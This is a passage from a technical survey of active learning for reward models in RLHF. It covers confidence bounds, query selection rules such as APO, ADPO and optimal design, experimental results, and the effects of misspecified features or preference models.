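To bound the loss, fix a prompt and let z be the features of its best response minus those of the response that the policy picks. The loss on this prompt is z·θ*. Under the averaged estimate θ̄, the chosen response scores at least as high as the best one, so z·θ̄ ≤ 0. Subtracting z·θ̄ can therefore only increase the loss, and

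z·θ* ≤ z·(θ* − θ̄) = (1/T) Σ z·(θ* − θ̂_t) ≤ (1/T) Σ β ‖z‖_{H_t⁻¹}.

Here H_t is the curvature matrix at the start of round t, evaluated at the estimate θ̂_t, and β is the largest radius over the T rounds. The last step applies the ellipsoid's error bound, so the loss is at most an average of radius times norm, but the norm is that of a z that depends on the unknown best response.

The selection rule removes this problem because, in each round t, the learner asks about the comparison z_t with the largest ‖·‖_{H_t⁻¹} norm in the pool. Since z compares two responses to the same prompt, the learner could have asked about it in any round, so ‖z‖_{H_t⁻¹} is at most ‖z_t‖_{H_t⁻¹}. This holds only if z is in the pool, so the guarantee covers only the pool's prompts and responses.

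We now need to bound the norms of the questions that the learner actually asked. Refitting θ̂ changes every slope in H_t, so it is hard to follow this matrix from round to round. The proof therefore replaces H_t with the smaller matrix V_t/κ, which raises the norms by at most √κ. Let q_t be the squared norm of z_t under V_t⁻¹, where V_t is the design matrix just before the answer. By Cauchy-Schwarz,

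loss ≤ (β√κ/T) Σ √q_t ≤ β √( (κ/T) Σ q_t ).

### The elliptical potential lemma

The sum of the q_t is at most about 2d log T, however the learner chooses the questions. This is because a question with a large norm also greatly increases the determinant of V, and the determinant's total growth is bounded.

Let V start as the identity. Adding z_t zₜᵀ multiplies the determinant by 1 + q_t, so

Σ log(1 + q_t) = log det V_{T+1} ≤ d log(1 + T/d),

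where the inequality is the earlier worst case, with all eigenvalues equal. Each z has length at most 1 and V is never smaller than the identity, so q_t is between 0 and 1. On that range q ≤ 2 log(1 + q), because the logarithm is concave and is at least q/2 at both ends. Therefore

Σ q_t ≤ 2d log(1 + T/d).

Substituting this into the bound on the loss gives

loss ≤ β √( 2κd log(1 + T/d) / T ),

which is the radius times √(κd/T), up to a logarithm. The radius is itself of order √d, so the loss falls like d√(κ/T) for a fixed S.

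The lemma needs a large enough regulariser, a condition that Das and colleagues omit. With one feature, a regulariser of 0.01 and a single comparison with z = 1, the sum is 100, but their formula gives an upper bound of 9.2. Their choice of λ is too small for the lemma whenever S is between about 0.5 and 11 in the units used here. Ji and colleagues state the lemma correctly in two versions, one that caps each q_t at 1 and one that sets a minimum regulariser.

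The cap repairs the proof for APO. Both θ* and θ̂_t have length at most S, so the error in any preference difference is at most 2S, even in rounds where q_t exceeds 1. Replacing q_t with its capped value and β√κ with the larger of β√κ and 2S leaves the rate unchanged.

### The size of the guarantee

With ten perpendicular pairs and 1,000 comparisons, a learner who uses V asks about each pair 100 times. The q_t then add up to 52, and the lemma's upper bound is 92. This bound is therefore fairly tight here, and most of the slack in the guarantee comes from β and κ.

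This slack is large. With ten features, S = 2 and δ = 0.05, the ellipsoid around the likelihood set with the better-tuned normal prior gives a loss bound of about 11 after 1,000 comparisons, although no reward gap can exceed 2. The bound falls below 2 only after about 120,000 comparisons. In practice the policy would do well much sooner. After 100 comparisons of a nearly even pair, the standard error of its preference difference is about 0.2, so the policy would rarely pick a response that is worse by 0.5.

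Averaging the estimates is also wasteful because it gives the early ones as much weight as the late ones. A learner that selects by V instead of H(θ̂) doesn't need to average. Adding a comparison to V can't increase any norm under V⁻¹, so the largest norm at the end is no greater than the largest norm in any earlier round. Its square is therefore at most the average of the q_t, and the last estimate alone has the same guarantee. Norms under H(θ̂)⁻¹ can grow when the estimate moves, which is why the proof for APO averages.

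Das and colleagues also extend the method beyond linear rewards. The width of a pair is then the most that any two functions in the confidence set differ on the probability that the first response beats the second. The learner also drops responses that the confidence set rules out as the best. For linear rewards under the Bradley-Terry model, the general bound is worse than the linear method's bound by a factor of √κ because its proof doesn't use self-concordance.

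### The case against uniform sampling

Developers usually pick prompts at random. Das and colleagues argue against this with the example from the first section, in which one of N prompts has an unusual z. In each round, random sampling misses that prompt with probability 1 − 1/N, and if α = 2 log(N − 1), the better response also wins with probability 1 − 1/N. So with probability at least 1 − 2T/N, the unusual prompt is never sampled in T rounds and the better response wins every round. The loss on the unusual prompt is then α/2.

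A width-based learner can recover θ* from two comparisons in this example. Suppose V started as the identity and the first question is about a common prompt. The unusual z then has squared norm 0.875 and the common one has 0.5, so the learner asks about the unusual prompt next. When N is 1,000, the better response wins both comparisons with probability 99.8%. If it does, the norm-constrained estimate equals θ*, because θ* points halfway between the two z's and has the maximum allowed length.

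But the theorem about APO doesn't establish this advantage. The length limit S must be at least α, which grows like log N, so κ is about (N − 1)², or about 998,000 for N = 1,000. After 50 comparisons, √(κd/T) is 200 before multiplying by the radius, while the random learner's loss is 6.9. Even with a radius of 1, APO would need about 42,000 comparisons before its bound fell below 6.9. The example assumes that T is much smaller than N, so APO's upper bound is vacuous wherever the lower bound applies.

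A large S is needed only to push the norm-constrained estimate to the boundary. A regularised estimate fails in the same way at S = 2, where the better response wins 73% of the time. If a learner samples 50 of 1,000 prompts at random, it has about a 95% chance of missing the unusual prompt and still getting the sign right on the others. Its loss on the unusual prompt is then 1.

Both versions measure the loss on the worst prompt. Averaged over all 1,000 prompts, the loss is 0.007 in the original example and 0.001 in the noisier one. Uniform sampling is therefore a poor choice when rare kinds of prompt matter as much as common ones, as in safety testing. The example gives little reason to avoid it when the goal is average quality.

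### Questions that don't depend on the answers

For their experiments, Das and colleagues change the algorithm to request comparisons in batches, update the estimate by gradient steps, and use the last estimate instead of the average. They also rank pairs by V instead of H(θ̂), because V takes less computation to update.

If the features are frozen, V depends only on the questions, so the learner can compute the whole list of questions before receiving any answers.

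Because the questions form a fixed design, the learner doesn't need the extra width that adaptive questions require, provided the sample size is set in advance. The ordinary large-sample interval then has its usual justification, and so does the narrower interval for one direction if the data meet its coverage condition. In the running example, the learner could use the large-sample interval for the pair with 72 wins, and that interval does determine which option is better.

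Several common practices would undo this. If the learner stops when the answers look clear, the intervals need to hold at every round. If developers retrain the whole network between batches, or add responses from a model trained on earlier answers, the features of later questions depend on those answers. The version of APO that uses H(θ̂), which Zhao and Jun implement, is adaptive even with frozen features, so it needs the martingale or likelihood sets.

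Selecting by width ignores the answers, so it keeps choosing pairs whose winner is already clear. Zhao and Jun give an example with d perpendicular pairs, one with a small reward gap ε and the rest with a gap of 1. Selecting by width takes about d/ε² comparisons to determine the sign of every gap, while a rule that also uses each interval's position takes about d + 1/ε².

Choosing comparisons in batches is also inefficient, because the learner takes the B pairs with the widest intervals under the same V, and many of them may be near-duplicates. Updating V after each selection would prevent this, and the learner can do so without waiting for answers.

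### Experiments with APO

Das and colleagues first tested the practical version on IMDb film reviews, where the goal was to write positive continuations. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 8,000 reviews and used it to compute the features. The pool had 5,000 preference pairs, labelled by a sentiment classifier, and they used another 2,000 pairs for validation. A reward model trained on 250 pairs chosen by APO, 5% of the pool, was more accurate than one trained on 2,000 randomly chosen pairs.

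They then trained a language model against each reward model using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The APO reward model was learned from 500 comparisons and the random one from 2,000. The language model trained against the APO reward model had a 60% win rate over the other, as measured by the classifier. In a separate test against the fine-tuned GPT-2, APO also had a higher win rate than the method of Mehta and colleagues.

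The second experiment used Gemma-2B and single-turn dialogues from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset. A 7-billion-parameter reward model based on Mistral supplied the ground-truth rewards. Das and colleagues built a training pool of 8,000 pairs:

| Reward gap between the two responses | Available pairs | Pairs in the training pool |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | about 7,500 | 4,500 |
| 1 to 3 | about 6,500 | 2,500 |
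| more than 3 | about 3,300 | 1,000 |

This raised the share of close pairs from 43% to 56%, which was expected to hurt random selection. APO was more accurate than random selection on 2,000 test pairs, with budgets of up to 4,000 comparisons and either 5 or 20 batches. After PPO training with reward models learned from 2,000 comparisons each, the APO policy again won 60% of the time, as judged by the same Mistral reward model.

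A win rate of 60% over 2,000 prompts has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the choice of test prompts can't explain the difference. But the standard error doesn't account for variation between training runs. The IMDb labels also contain no randomness, since the more positive text always wins, so a few comparisons are more informative than they would be with human annotators.

The theory does little to explain why 250 comparisons were enough. Even the smallest GPT-2 has 768 features, so at least 518 directions had no data. The regulariser was 0.00001, which makes the norm in an unexplored direction very large. The learner therefore mostly picks pairs whose z has a large component outside the span of earlier comparisons. This favours new directions, but it also favours long z's, meaning pairs of responses with very different features. Comparing APO with random selection doesn't separate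 these two effects. Ranking pairs by the length of z alone would have been a useful control.

The benefit was smaller in Li and colleagues' UltraFeedback experiment, where essentially the same selection rule beat random selection by at most 1.4 points. A large gain like the one on IMDb probably requires a pool with many redundant pairs.

### Asking only when the width exceeds a cut-off

Active Proximal Policy Optimization (APPO), the method of Ji and colleagues, suits a learner that can't search a pool. Prompts arrive at random, and the learner decides whether to request a comparison for each one. It draws one response at random as a baseline and finds the response with the highest upper bound on its advantage over that baseline. If the norm of the two responses' feature difference under V⁻¹ exceeds a threshold Γ, the learner requests a comparison. Otherwise, it shows the two responses without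 requesting one.

The printed line for this test uses the norm under V, but the text and the proof both use V⁻¹. Omitting the inverse reverses the rule, since the norm under V is largest in directions with the most data. The learner would keep querying pairs in those directions and skip pairs in directions with little data.

The elliptical potential lemma limits the number of questions. If every question has a squared norm of at least Γ², the squared norms of n questions sum to at least nΓ², and the lemma bounds this sum by order d log n. So n is at most of order (d/Γ²) log(1/Γ), no matter how many prompts arrive.

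Ji and colleagues choose Γ so that 2βΓ is less than Δ, the smallest nonzero reward gap between a best response and any other response to the same prompt. In rounds without a query, the learner's loss is at most 2βΓ, which is less than Δ, so it must be zero. The learner therefore loses reward only in rounds with a query. Up to logarithmic factors, the total loss is of order d²/Δ and the number of queries is of order d²/Δ², and neither depends on the number of rounds.

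Both bounds implicitly contain a factor of κ², because the radius β is proportional to κ and Γ must therefore be proportional to 1/κ. With ten features, S = 2, δ = 0.05 and Δ = 0.5, the κ-based radius requires a Γ of about 0.004. The lemma's upper bound is then about 17 million questions. With ten perpendicular pairs, the learner would stop after about 580,000 questions, which is still impractical. The learner also needs a value for Δ, and Ji and colleagues suggest a grid search when it is unknown.

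The counting argument also has a gap. After a pair passes the test, the printed algorithm redraws the first response from the current policy and queries this new pair. The new pair's norm may be smaller than Γ, or even zero if the redrawn response is the same as the baseline response. Querying the pair that passed the test would restore the bound on the number of queries, but the proof of the total loss bound relies on the redrawn response.

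### Replacing the width with a predicted gap

For language models, Ji and colleagues use a different test in Active Direct Preference Optimization (ADPO). It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. ADPO uses the model's predicted reward gap instead of V. It requests an answer only when the gap is small, and otherwise trains the model on its own prediction as if that were an answer.

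The printed formula has this inequality the wrong way round, so it would select pairs with large gaps for questions. Ji and colleagues' results show that they actually selected pairs with small gaps, because raising the cut-off from 1.0 to 1.8 increased the number of questions from 16,000 to 43,000, whereas the printed rule would have reduced it. At their preferred cut-off of 1.5, the learner asks about a pair when the model predicts less than an 82% chance of winning for the higher-scoring option.

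They trained Zephyr-7B, a model based on Mistral-7B, on a dataset with about 62,000 prompts and scored it on six benchmarks:

| Method | Labels used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| DPO | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| ADPO without its own predictions as labels | 43,000 | 58.50 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |

ADPO beat DPO with about half the labels, but the table gives little evidence that the query rule helped. DPO had already reached almost its final score after 35,700 labels. When Ji and colleagues removed the model's own predictions from the training data, ADPO scored slightly below this DPO checkpoint despite using more labels. The improvement therefore seems to come from training on the predictions. ADPO scored 3.6 points higher than DPO on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but slightly lower on the other five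 benchmarks combined.

A predicted gap also can't replace a width, because a model can predict a large gap for a pair on which it has no relevant data. In the example with one unusual prompt among 1,000, the norm-constrained estimate predicts a logit of −6.9 for that prompt, but the true value is +6.9. A learner using ADPO's test would skip the question because the predicted gap is large, then train on the wrong answer. With APO, it would ask about that prompt almost immediately.

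## Planning comparisons by experimental design

A learner that ranks pairs by V can choose its questions without seeing any answers, so it can also plan all T of them together. Statisticians call such a plan a design. It gives each z in the pool a share π(z) of the comparisons, and the shares sum to 1. Write

V_π = Σ π(z) z zᵀ.

Without a regulariser, T comparisons that follow the plan give V = T·V_π.

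### Two criteria with the same solution

D-optimal design maximises the determinant of V_π. The volume of a confidence ellipsoid with radius β is proportional to β^d/√(det V), so this minimises the volume for a given β. G-optimal design minimises the largest value of ‖z‖²_{V_π⁻¹} over the pool, which makes the widest interval as narrow as possible.

Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the same plans solve both problems. If the pool spans the whole space, the largest squared norm under an optimal plan is exactly d. The proof is short. Averaged over the plan, the squared norm is

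Σ π(z) ‖z‖²_{V_π⁻¹} = trace(V_π⁻¹ V_π) = d,

so the largest one can't be below d. Moving a small share of the comparisons to a particular z changes log det V_π at the rate ‖z‖²_{V_π⁻¹} − d. At the maximum of the determinant no such move helps, so no squared norm exceeds d.

T planned comparisons therefore reduce every ‖z‖_{V⁻¹} to at most √(d/T). With ten features and 1,000 comparisons, the largest squared norm is 0.01. For a learner that picks the widest interval each time, the elliptical potential lemma guarantees only that this value is at most 0.092.

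The two methods differ less in practice than their guarantees do. The Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a standard way to compute the plan, repeatedly moves some weight to the pair with the largest norm. Picking the pair with the widest interval under V does the same, with a step of 1/t at comparison t, so it approaches the same plan. Planning should therefore help most when there are few comparisons per feature.

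The learner has to round the plan to whole numbers of comparisons. Some optimal plan uses at most d(d+1)/2 different z's, so rounding its counts up adds at most that many comparisons. This limit is 55 for ten features and about 8.4 million for 4,096.

### A pool of three pairs

Suppose the pool contains A = (1, 0), B = (0, 0.5) and C = (0.6, 0.8). One plan divides the comparisons between A and B because they are perpendicular. The table compares this plan with two others.

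| Plan | Squared norm of A | Squared norm of B | Squared norm of C | det V_π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half A, half B | 2 | 2 | 5.84 | 0.063 |
| One third each | 2.72 | 1.04 | 2.23 | 0.109 |
| Half A, half C | 2 | 1.06 | 2 | 0.160 |

The last plan is optimal, because no squared norm exceeds d = 2. It gives a more precise estimate of B's preference difference than the first plan, even though it never uses B and the first plan uses B for half its comparisons. B is short, so each answer about it gives little information about the second weight. After 100 comparisons, C has norm 0.14 under the optimal plan and 0.24 under the first plan.

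Planning matters more when useful pairs are rare. In an example from Das and colleagues, one of 1,000 prompts is unusual. Uniform sampling gives that prompt 0.1% of the comparisons, so its squared norm under V_π⁻¹ is 1,000. The optimal plan gives it half of the comparisons, which lowers the squared norm to 2 and makes its confidence interval 22 times narrower.

### How the sigmoid changes the plan

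The precision of the estimate depends on H(θ*) rather than V, so the best plan depends on the reward function the learner is trying to find. With one feature, planning with V always means choosing the longest z, but Mason and colleagues note that the best design for a logistic model sometimes uses a shorter one.

The two criteria can also lead to different designs when slopes are included. Suppose two pairs have perpendicular difference vectors of length 1 and logits 0 and 4. The determinant of H is largest when each pair gets half the comparisons, whatever the slopes are. To equalise the widths of the logit intervals, the learner must give 93% of the comparisons to the pair with logit 4, because each of its comparisons gives little information. The Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem still applies to the vectors √σ′·z, but it then bounds σ′‖z‖²_{H⁻¹} rather than the squared width.

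A learner can deal with the unknown slopes in several ways. The simplest is to plan with V, which keeps every squared norm under H⁻¹ to at most κd/T because H is at least V/κ. Mason and colleagues describe a more careful method, in which the learner first collects enough answers to build a confidence set and then chooses the plan with the smallest worst-case width over that set. The learner can also plug an estimate θ̂ into H and update the plan after each batch.

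Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) tested a simple version of the plug-in method in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*. They simulated 500 comparisons from a pool of 400 pairs with 36 features. The plug-in learners followed the V-based plan for the first m comparisons, then switched to a D-optimal plan for H(θ̂). The table gives averages over 100 runs.

| Plan | Largest squared error in a preference difference | Pairs in the wrong order |
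|---|---|---|
| V throughout | 15.8 ± 1.1 | 10.7% ± 0.2 |
| H(θ̂) after 400 comparisons | 19.8 ± 1.5 | 10.4% ± 0.3 |
| H(θ̂) after 300 | 30.5 ± 3.0 | 10.3% ± 0.2 |
| H(θ̂) after 200 | 65.8 ± 13.7 | 11.4% ± 0.3 |
| H(θ̂) after 100 | 100.4 ± 10.7 | 14.2% ± 0.3 |
| H(θ*), for reference | 9.2 ± 0.8 | 9.2% ± 0.2 |

Knowing the true slopes would have cut the squared error by 42%, but using estimated slopes increased it. With fewer than three answers per feature, θ̂ probably exaggerates many reward gaps, so the plan leaves out pairs that look lopsided but aren't. The later switches ordered about as many pairs correctly as the V-based plan did. Each learner updated its plan only once, so the experiment doesn't show how well repeated updates would work.

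Even the V-based plan left an error of about 4 in the worst preference difference, although it ordered 89% of pairs correctly. V seems the better choice for small budgets, and it keeps the design fixed.

### Plans for reward models and rankings

Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) apply the theorem directly to preference data in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*. Their method, ODPO, computes a near-optimal plan for the whole pool, sends all the chosen pairs to annotators in one batch, and fits the reward model once. The policy then picks the response with the highest estimated reward for each prompt. They assume S = 2 in the units used here.

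The loss on the worst prompt is at most the radius times the largest norm. This product is of order √d · √(d/T) = d/√T, up to logarithms. Scheid and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than constant and logarithmic factors. However, the constants in the two bounds are far apart. With 16 features, 10,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, the lower bound is 0.0003 and the upper bound is 14, even though no loss can exceed 2. The researchers report no experiments showing how large typical losses are.

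The printed algorithm also has a rounding problem. It starts Frank-Wolfe from equal shares for all pairs, and later steps shrink these shares but never to zero. It then rounds each pair's number of comparisons up, so annotators would have to label every pair in the pool at least once. Starting from a small set of pairs that spans the space would avoid this.

Planning also requires the whole pool in advance. Scheid and colleagues give an example in which prompts arrive one at a time and the learner can't return to earlier ones. Every prompt but the last concerns one feature, and the last concerns another. The learner gets only one answer about the second feature, so its expected loss stays above a fixed positive number however large T is.

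Mukherjee and colleagues extend the theorem to questions with K answers, which an annotator ranks from best to worst. They use the Plackett-Luce model, in which the annotator picks each answer as the best with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, then repeats this with the remaining answers. Each question contributes the sum of z zᵀ over all its pairs of answers. Under the optimal plan, the squared norms of these pairs sum to at most d for every question. After n rankings, the squared errors on any question sum to at most order K⁶(d² + d log(1/δ))/n. Mukherjee and colleagues say the dependence on K may be loose.

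The experiments tested the method, Dope, on 2,000 questions from each of two datasets, with feedback simulated from a fitted Plackett-Luce model. On Nectar, which had five answers per question and 100 features, Dope was as accurate after 150 rankings as APO was after 500 queries. But the version of APO tested splits each question into pairs of answers, so each query gives it less information than a ranking of all five.

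The Anthropic dataset allows a fairer comparison of the methods because each question has only two answers. With 36 features, Dope needed 300 comparisons to match what APO and uniform sampling achieved with 1,000. Such a large difference between Dope and APO is surprising if both methods approach the same plan, and it may partly reflect the paper's implementation of APO. Because the simulated preferences follow the model exactly, the results don't show how much planning would reduce the number of comparisons needed from human annotators.

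### Batches of trajectories

In reinforcement learning, the learner has to find policies that produce the trajectories it compares, rather than pick trajectories from a pool. Searching for the two policies with the widest confidence interval for the difference between them is computationally intractable in general. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) replaces this search with randomised exploration. In each round, the learner draws a reward parameter from a normal distribution with mean θ̂ and covariance β²V⁻¹, trains a policy for it, and records trajectories. The draws vary most in the directions where V is smallest, so the policies tend to explore directions the comparisons haven't yet covered.

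The learner waits to query new trajectory pairs until they would raise the determinant of the design matrix by a chosen factor. It then selects pairs greedily, each time choosing the one that raises the determinant most. It stops when the determinant reaches the value that querying every new pair would give, or when it has used as many queries as there are new pairs. Batches usually contain redundant pairs, so fewer queries are often enough.

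Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that the total loss over T rounds is of order √(κd³T), up to logarithms, with only about d log T batches. They don't guarantee fewer questions, and they cite a result of Sekhari and colleagues that, in the worst case, any method with a loss of order √T needs a number of questions proportional to T.

The experiment used a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright, with preferences computed from the built-in reward. Over ten runs of 30 rounds each, the version with D-optimal batches reached the highest reward and used the fewest comparisons. Even the version that compared every pair used only 150 comparisons, while standard reinforcement learning with direct access to the reward evaluated it 4.9 million times. Balancing a pole is a very simple task, so this mainly shows that the method works in practice.

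### Where the interval lies

All these plans aim for narrow intervals. Zhao and Jun argue that width is the wrong target when the goal is only to identify the better option. For the difference in reward between two options, a wide interval from 1 to 5 shows which is better because it excludes zero, while a narrow one from −0.1 to 0.2 does not.

Their criterion follows from the condition for a correct sign. The estimate has the right sign whenever its error is smaller than |z·θ*|. Suppose the error is at most c‖z‖_{H⁻¹} for every pair, where c is the interval's multiplier and H = T·H_π is the curvature matrix at θ* after T comparisons. All signs are then correct if

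c ‖z‖_{H_π⁻¹} / √T < |z·θ*| for every z in the pool.

Solving for T shows that the learner needs more than c² times the largest value of ‖z‖²_{H_π⁻¹}/(z·θ*)². The best plan minimises this maximum, and its value is

ρ* = min over π of max over z of ‖z‖²_{H_π⁻¹} / (z·θ*)².

G-optimal design has the same form without the division by the squared preference difference, and with V in place of H.

For perpendicular pairs of length 1 with reward gaps x₁, …, x_d, the best plan gives each pair a share of the comparisons proportional to 1/(σ′(x)x²), and ρ* is the sum of this quantity over the pairs. If nine pairs have a gap of 1 and a tenth has a gap of 0.1, each of the nine contributes about 5 and the tenth contributes about 401. ρ* is then about 447, and the tenth pair gets 90% of the comparisons. Dividing the comparisons equally gives a value of about 4,010 instead of 447, so that plan needs about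 nine times as many comparisons.

The criterion gives too much weight to very easy pairs. A gap of 6 contributes 11 to the sum, while a gap of 2.4 contributes only 2.3, even though the larger gap's sign is easier to determine. This happens because the formula depends on how precisely the learner can measure the gap, and large gaps are hard to measure precisely.

### The label bound and its warm-up

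The learner doesn't know θ*, so Zhao and Jun approximate the plan in rounds. The learner starts with a G-optimal warm-up, which they take from Jun and colleagues. In each round after that, it computes a plan from the latest estimate, collects new answers, and drops the pairs whose signs are now clear. The precision target halves every round. At the end, the learner repeats all the questions from these rounds to get a fixed design, as described earlier.

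With probability at least 1 − δ, the rounds take a number of labels of order ρ* plus terms for the warm-up and the coverage condition, up to logarithms. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound. Any method that gets every sign right with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the parameter, needs on average at least

(8/κ) ρ* log(1/(2.4δ))

comparisons, where κ here depends on the largest true logit. The ρ* term is therefore close to optimal when logits are moderate.

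The other terms are much larger in practice. In the example with ten pairs and δ = 0.05, the lower bound is about 1,500 comparisons, while the warm-up formula alone gives 1.9 million. The term in ρ* would exceed the warm-up only if the smallest gap were around 0.02 or less. The learner must also know a lower bound on the sigmoid's slope to set the warm-up's length.

### A greedy rule that depends on β

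Zhao and Jun also propose a rule that needs neither a warm-up nor an optimisation over plans. It asks about the pair with the largest value of

D(z) − |z·θ̂|,

where D(z) is the interval's half-width. This is how much the interval would have to shrink to exclude zero. A negative value means that it already does.

Unlike selection by width, this rule depends on β. In the two-feature example from the first section with β = 2, the pair (0, 1) has the widest interval, 0.41 ± 0.60, and a score of 0.20. The pair (1, −1)/√2 has the interval 0.07 ± 0.45 and a score of 0.39, so the greedy rule picks it. With β = 5.2, which gives 95% coverage in that example, (0, 1) scores 1.16 and (1, −1)/√2 scores 1.11, so the rule picks (0, 1). When β is very large, the rule becomes selection by width, and when β is very small, it becomes uncertainty sampling, which picks the pair with the smallest estimated gap.

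This helps explain the results on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset. Zhao and Jun trained a linear reward model on frozen Gemma 2 features, requested labels in batches of 50, and averaged over 50 runs. D-optimal selection did well early but improved slowly after that, while uncertainty sampling started slowly but nearly caught up. The greedy rule was more accurate than both, and beat random selection, APO and a method that queries pairs whose lower confidence bound is below a threshold.

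In another test, the reward models picked the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models judged the choices. The greedy rule beat all five baselines at each of three label budgets, but some confidence intervals for its lead included zero. Its lead over D-optimal selection was one of its smaller ones. Zhao and Jun call that baseline non-adaptive, although their formula for it uses slopes at the current estimate.

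In the simulations described earlier, sixty of the 100 pairs had gaps between 0.61 and 1, and the other forty had gaps between 0.045 and 0.09. The round-based method had certified more signs than any baseline after both 10,048 and 20,000 labels. Uncertainty sampling did much worse than the rest because it repeatedly selected the forty close pairs, which all lie in one plane, so its labels gave little information about the other directions. The certification test compares width with estimated gap, which is nearly what the round-based method optimises, so the measure favours that method.

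### Matching the criterion to the goal

Zhao and Jun's criterion suits a learner that needs the sign of every pair, for example to produce a complete ranking. It allocates most comparisons to near-ties, where a mistake loses the least reward. In the example with ten pairs, 90% of the comparisons go towards avoiding an error that would lose 0.1 in reward. Getting that sign right also barely improves accuracy on human labels, because annotators prefer the better option only 52.5% of the time.

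A learner that must identify the best response to each prompt doesn't need to order the others, so it can restrict the maximum in ρ* to pairs that include the best one. With eight responses to a prompt, this leaves 7 pairs instead of 28. More often the goal is only to avoid losing much reward, in which case a near-tie between the top responses is harmless. Plans that minimise width suit this goal, because the loss on a prompt is at most the error in one preference difference.

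Interval width is also the natural criterion when the goal is accurate reward gaps. Training a language model against a reward model depends on the size of the rewards as well as their order, so an interval from 1 to 5 for a gap is still a problem even though the gap is clearly positive. The learner should ideally measure width with H, because lopsided pairs have the least accurate gaps.

### When a gap approaches zero

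Zhao and Jun assume that no pair is exactly tied. This assumption is essential because a gap of ε contributes about 4/ε² to ρ* in the perpendicular example. Reducing the smallest gap there from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the lower bound from 1,500 to about 130,000 comparisons. With an exact tie, ρ* is infinite, and a valid interval for the tied pair will probably never exclude zero. The greedy rule would determine the other signs and then use nearly all its remaining comparisons trying to resolve the tie.

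Preference data often contain pairs of equally good responses, so a practical method needs a tolerance. The learner can replace |z·θ*| in the criterion with the larger of |z·θ*| and a constant ε, and call a pair tied when its whole interval lies between −ε and ε. With a tolerance of 0.2, pairs count as tied if the better option wins at most 55% of the time. In the example with ten pairs, this tolerance lowers the criterion from 447 to about 146. If ε is larger than every gap, the denominator is the same for all pairs and the criterion reduces to minimising the largest width.

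## When the features or the preference model are wrong

A confidence set can cover the true parameter θ* only if such a parameter exists. The proofs assume that θ*, applied to one set of features through the sigmoid, gives the mean of every answer, regardless of who answers or what came before. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists similar assumptions, including transitive preferences and no annotator effects, and notes that real data often violate them. When the assumptions fail, more data narrows the interval without correcting its location.

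### Rewards that are not linear in the features

Suppose a prompt has a short, a medium and a long answer, and the only feature is length, with values 0, 0.5 and 1. The true rewards are 0, 1 and 0.5, so the medium answer is the favorite. Annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but no reward of the form θ × length fits them.

The learner splits its comparisons equally between medium against short and long against medium, so z is 0.5 every time. The longer answer wins 73% of the first group and 38% of the second, which is 55% overall. The estimate therefore settles at θ = 0.44, and the learner predicts that the long answer beats the medium one by 0.22. The true difference is −0.5. With S = 2, δ = 0.05 and the estimate at this limit, the 95% intervals for the difference are:

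| Comparisons | Likelihood set, normal prior | κ-based ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00 to 0.43 | −0.36 to 0.79 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 0.02 to 0.42 |
| 100,000 | 0.19 to 0.24 | 0.15 to 0.28 |

None of these intervals contains the true value, and from 10,000 comparisons on, even the κ-based ellipsoid confidently picks the wrong answer.

The proof fails at the martingale step, which requires the noise y − σ(z·θ) to average zero for each question. At θ = 0.44, the noise averages +0.18 when the learner compares medium with short and −0.18 when it compares long with medium. These averages cancel only when summed across the two questions, so the estimate settles and looks trustworthy.

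The limit also depends on which pairs are compared. If 90% of the comparisons are long against medium, the estimate goes to −0.70 instead. A learner that selects by width under V does worse, because it always asks about long against short, the pair with the longest z, and never tests the medium answer. Its estimate goes to 0.5, so it picks the long answer and loses 0.5 however many questions it asks.

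If the learner draws questions at random from a fixed mix, a "sandwich" variance estimate, which uses the observed errors instead of the model's variance, gives a valid large-sample interval for the best-fitting θ. But that interval covers 0.44, which doesn't help someone choose an answer. The consistency guarantees in *Mind the Gap* (2026) also allow for a wrong model, but include an extra term for the approximation error, which is zero if the Bradley-Terry model holds and the class of reward functions contains the true one.

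A learner who knows that some linear reward predicts every preference difference to within ε can restore coverage by adding κε√t/4 to β and ε to each interval. The addition to β is enough because the misfit shifts the mean of each answer by at most ε/4, which adds at most ε√t/4 to the noise norm after t comparisons. With ten perpendicular directions, S = 2 and ε = 0.1, the addition to β alone keeps the half-width above 0.75, however many comparisons the learner makes.

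Inaccurate features have a similar effect. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), the learner sees only part of the environment's state and computes features from its beliefs about the rest. The error bound has a statistical term that shrinks like one over the square root of the number of comparisons, and two bias terms that more comparisons don't reduce. With the regulariser specified in the theorem, both bias terms are roughly proportional to the square root of the belief error, so halving them requires cutting the belief error to a quarter.

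### Features that change during training

When developers train the whole network on the comparisons, the z of an old comparison depends on its answer. The martingale proof requires z to be known before the answer arrives, so the proof no longer applies.

Suppose annotators compare 100 pairs of equally good responses, so every answer is a coin flip. A flexible network can learn a feature that is exactly 1 higher for the winner of each pair. The data then consist of 100 wins out of 100 with z = 1, and the uniform-prior likelihood set for S = 4 runs from 2.0 to 4, although the true difference is 0. Most networks overfit less than this, but the interval is still too narrow and too far from zero.

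One repair is to train the features on old answers, freeze them, and build the confidence set from new answers only. This makes the z's valid again, but the confidence set loses the information in the old answers, and the reward still has to be linear in the new features.

Likelihood sets that use a forecaster's actual log loss are more useful because they can provide a warning that the model is wrong. If the forecaster predicts much better than every θ, the set becomes empty, and the learner can reject the model. The forecaster can even be a network that developers retrain after every answer, as long as the learner computes the log loss of each θ with fixed features.

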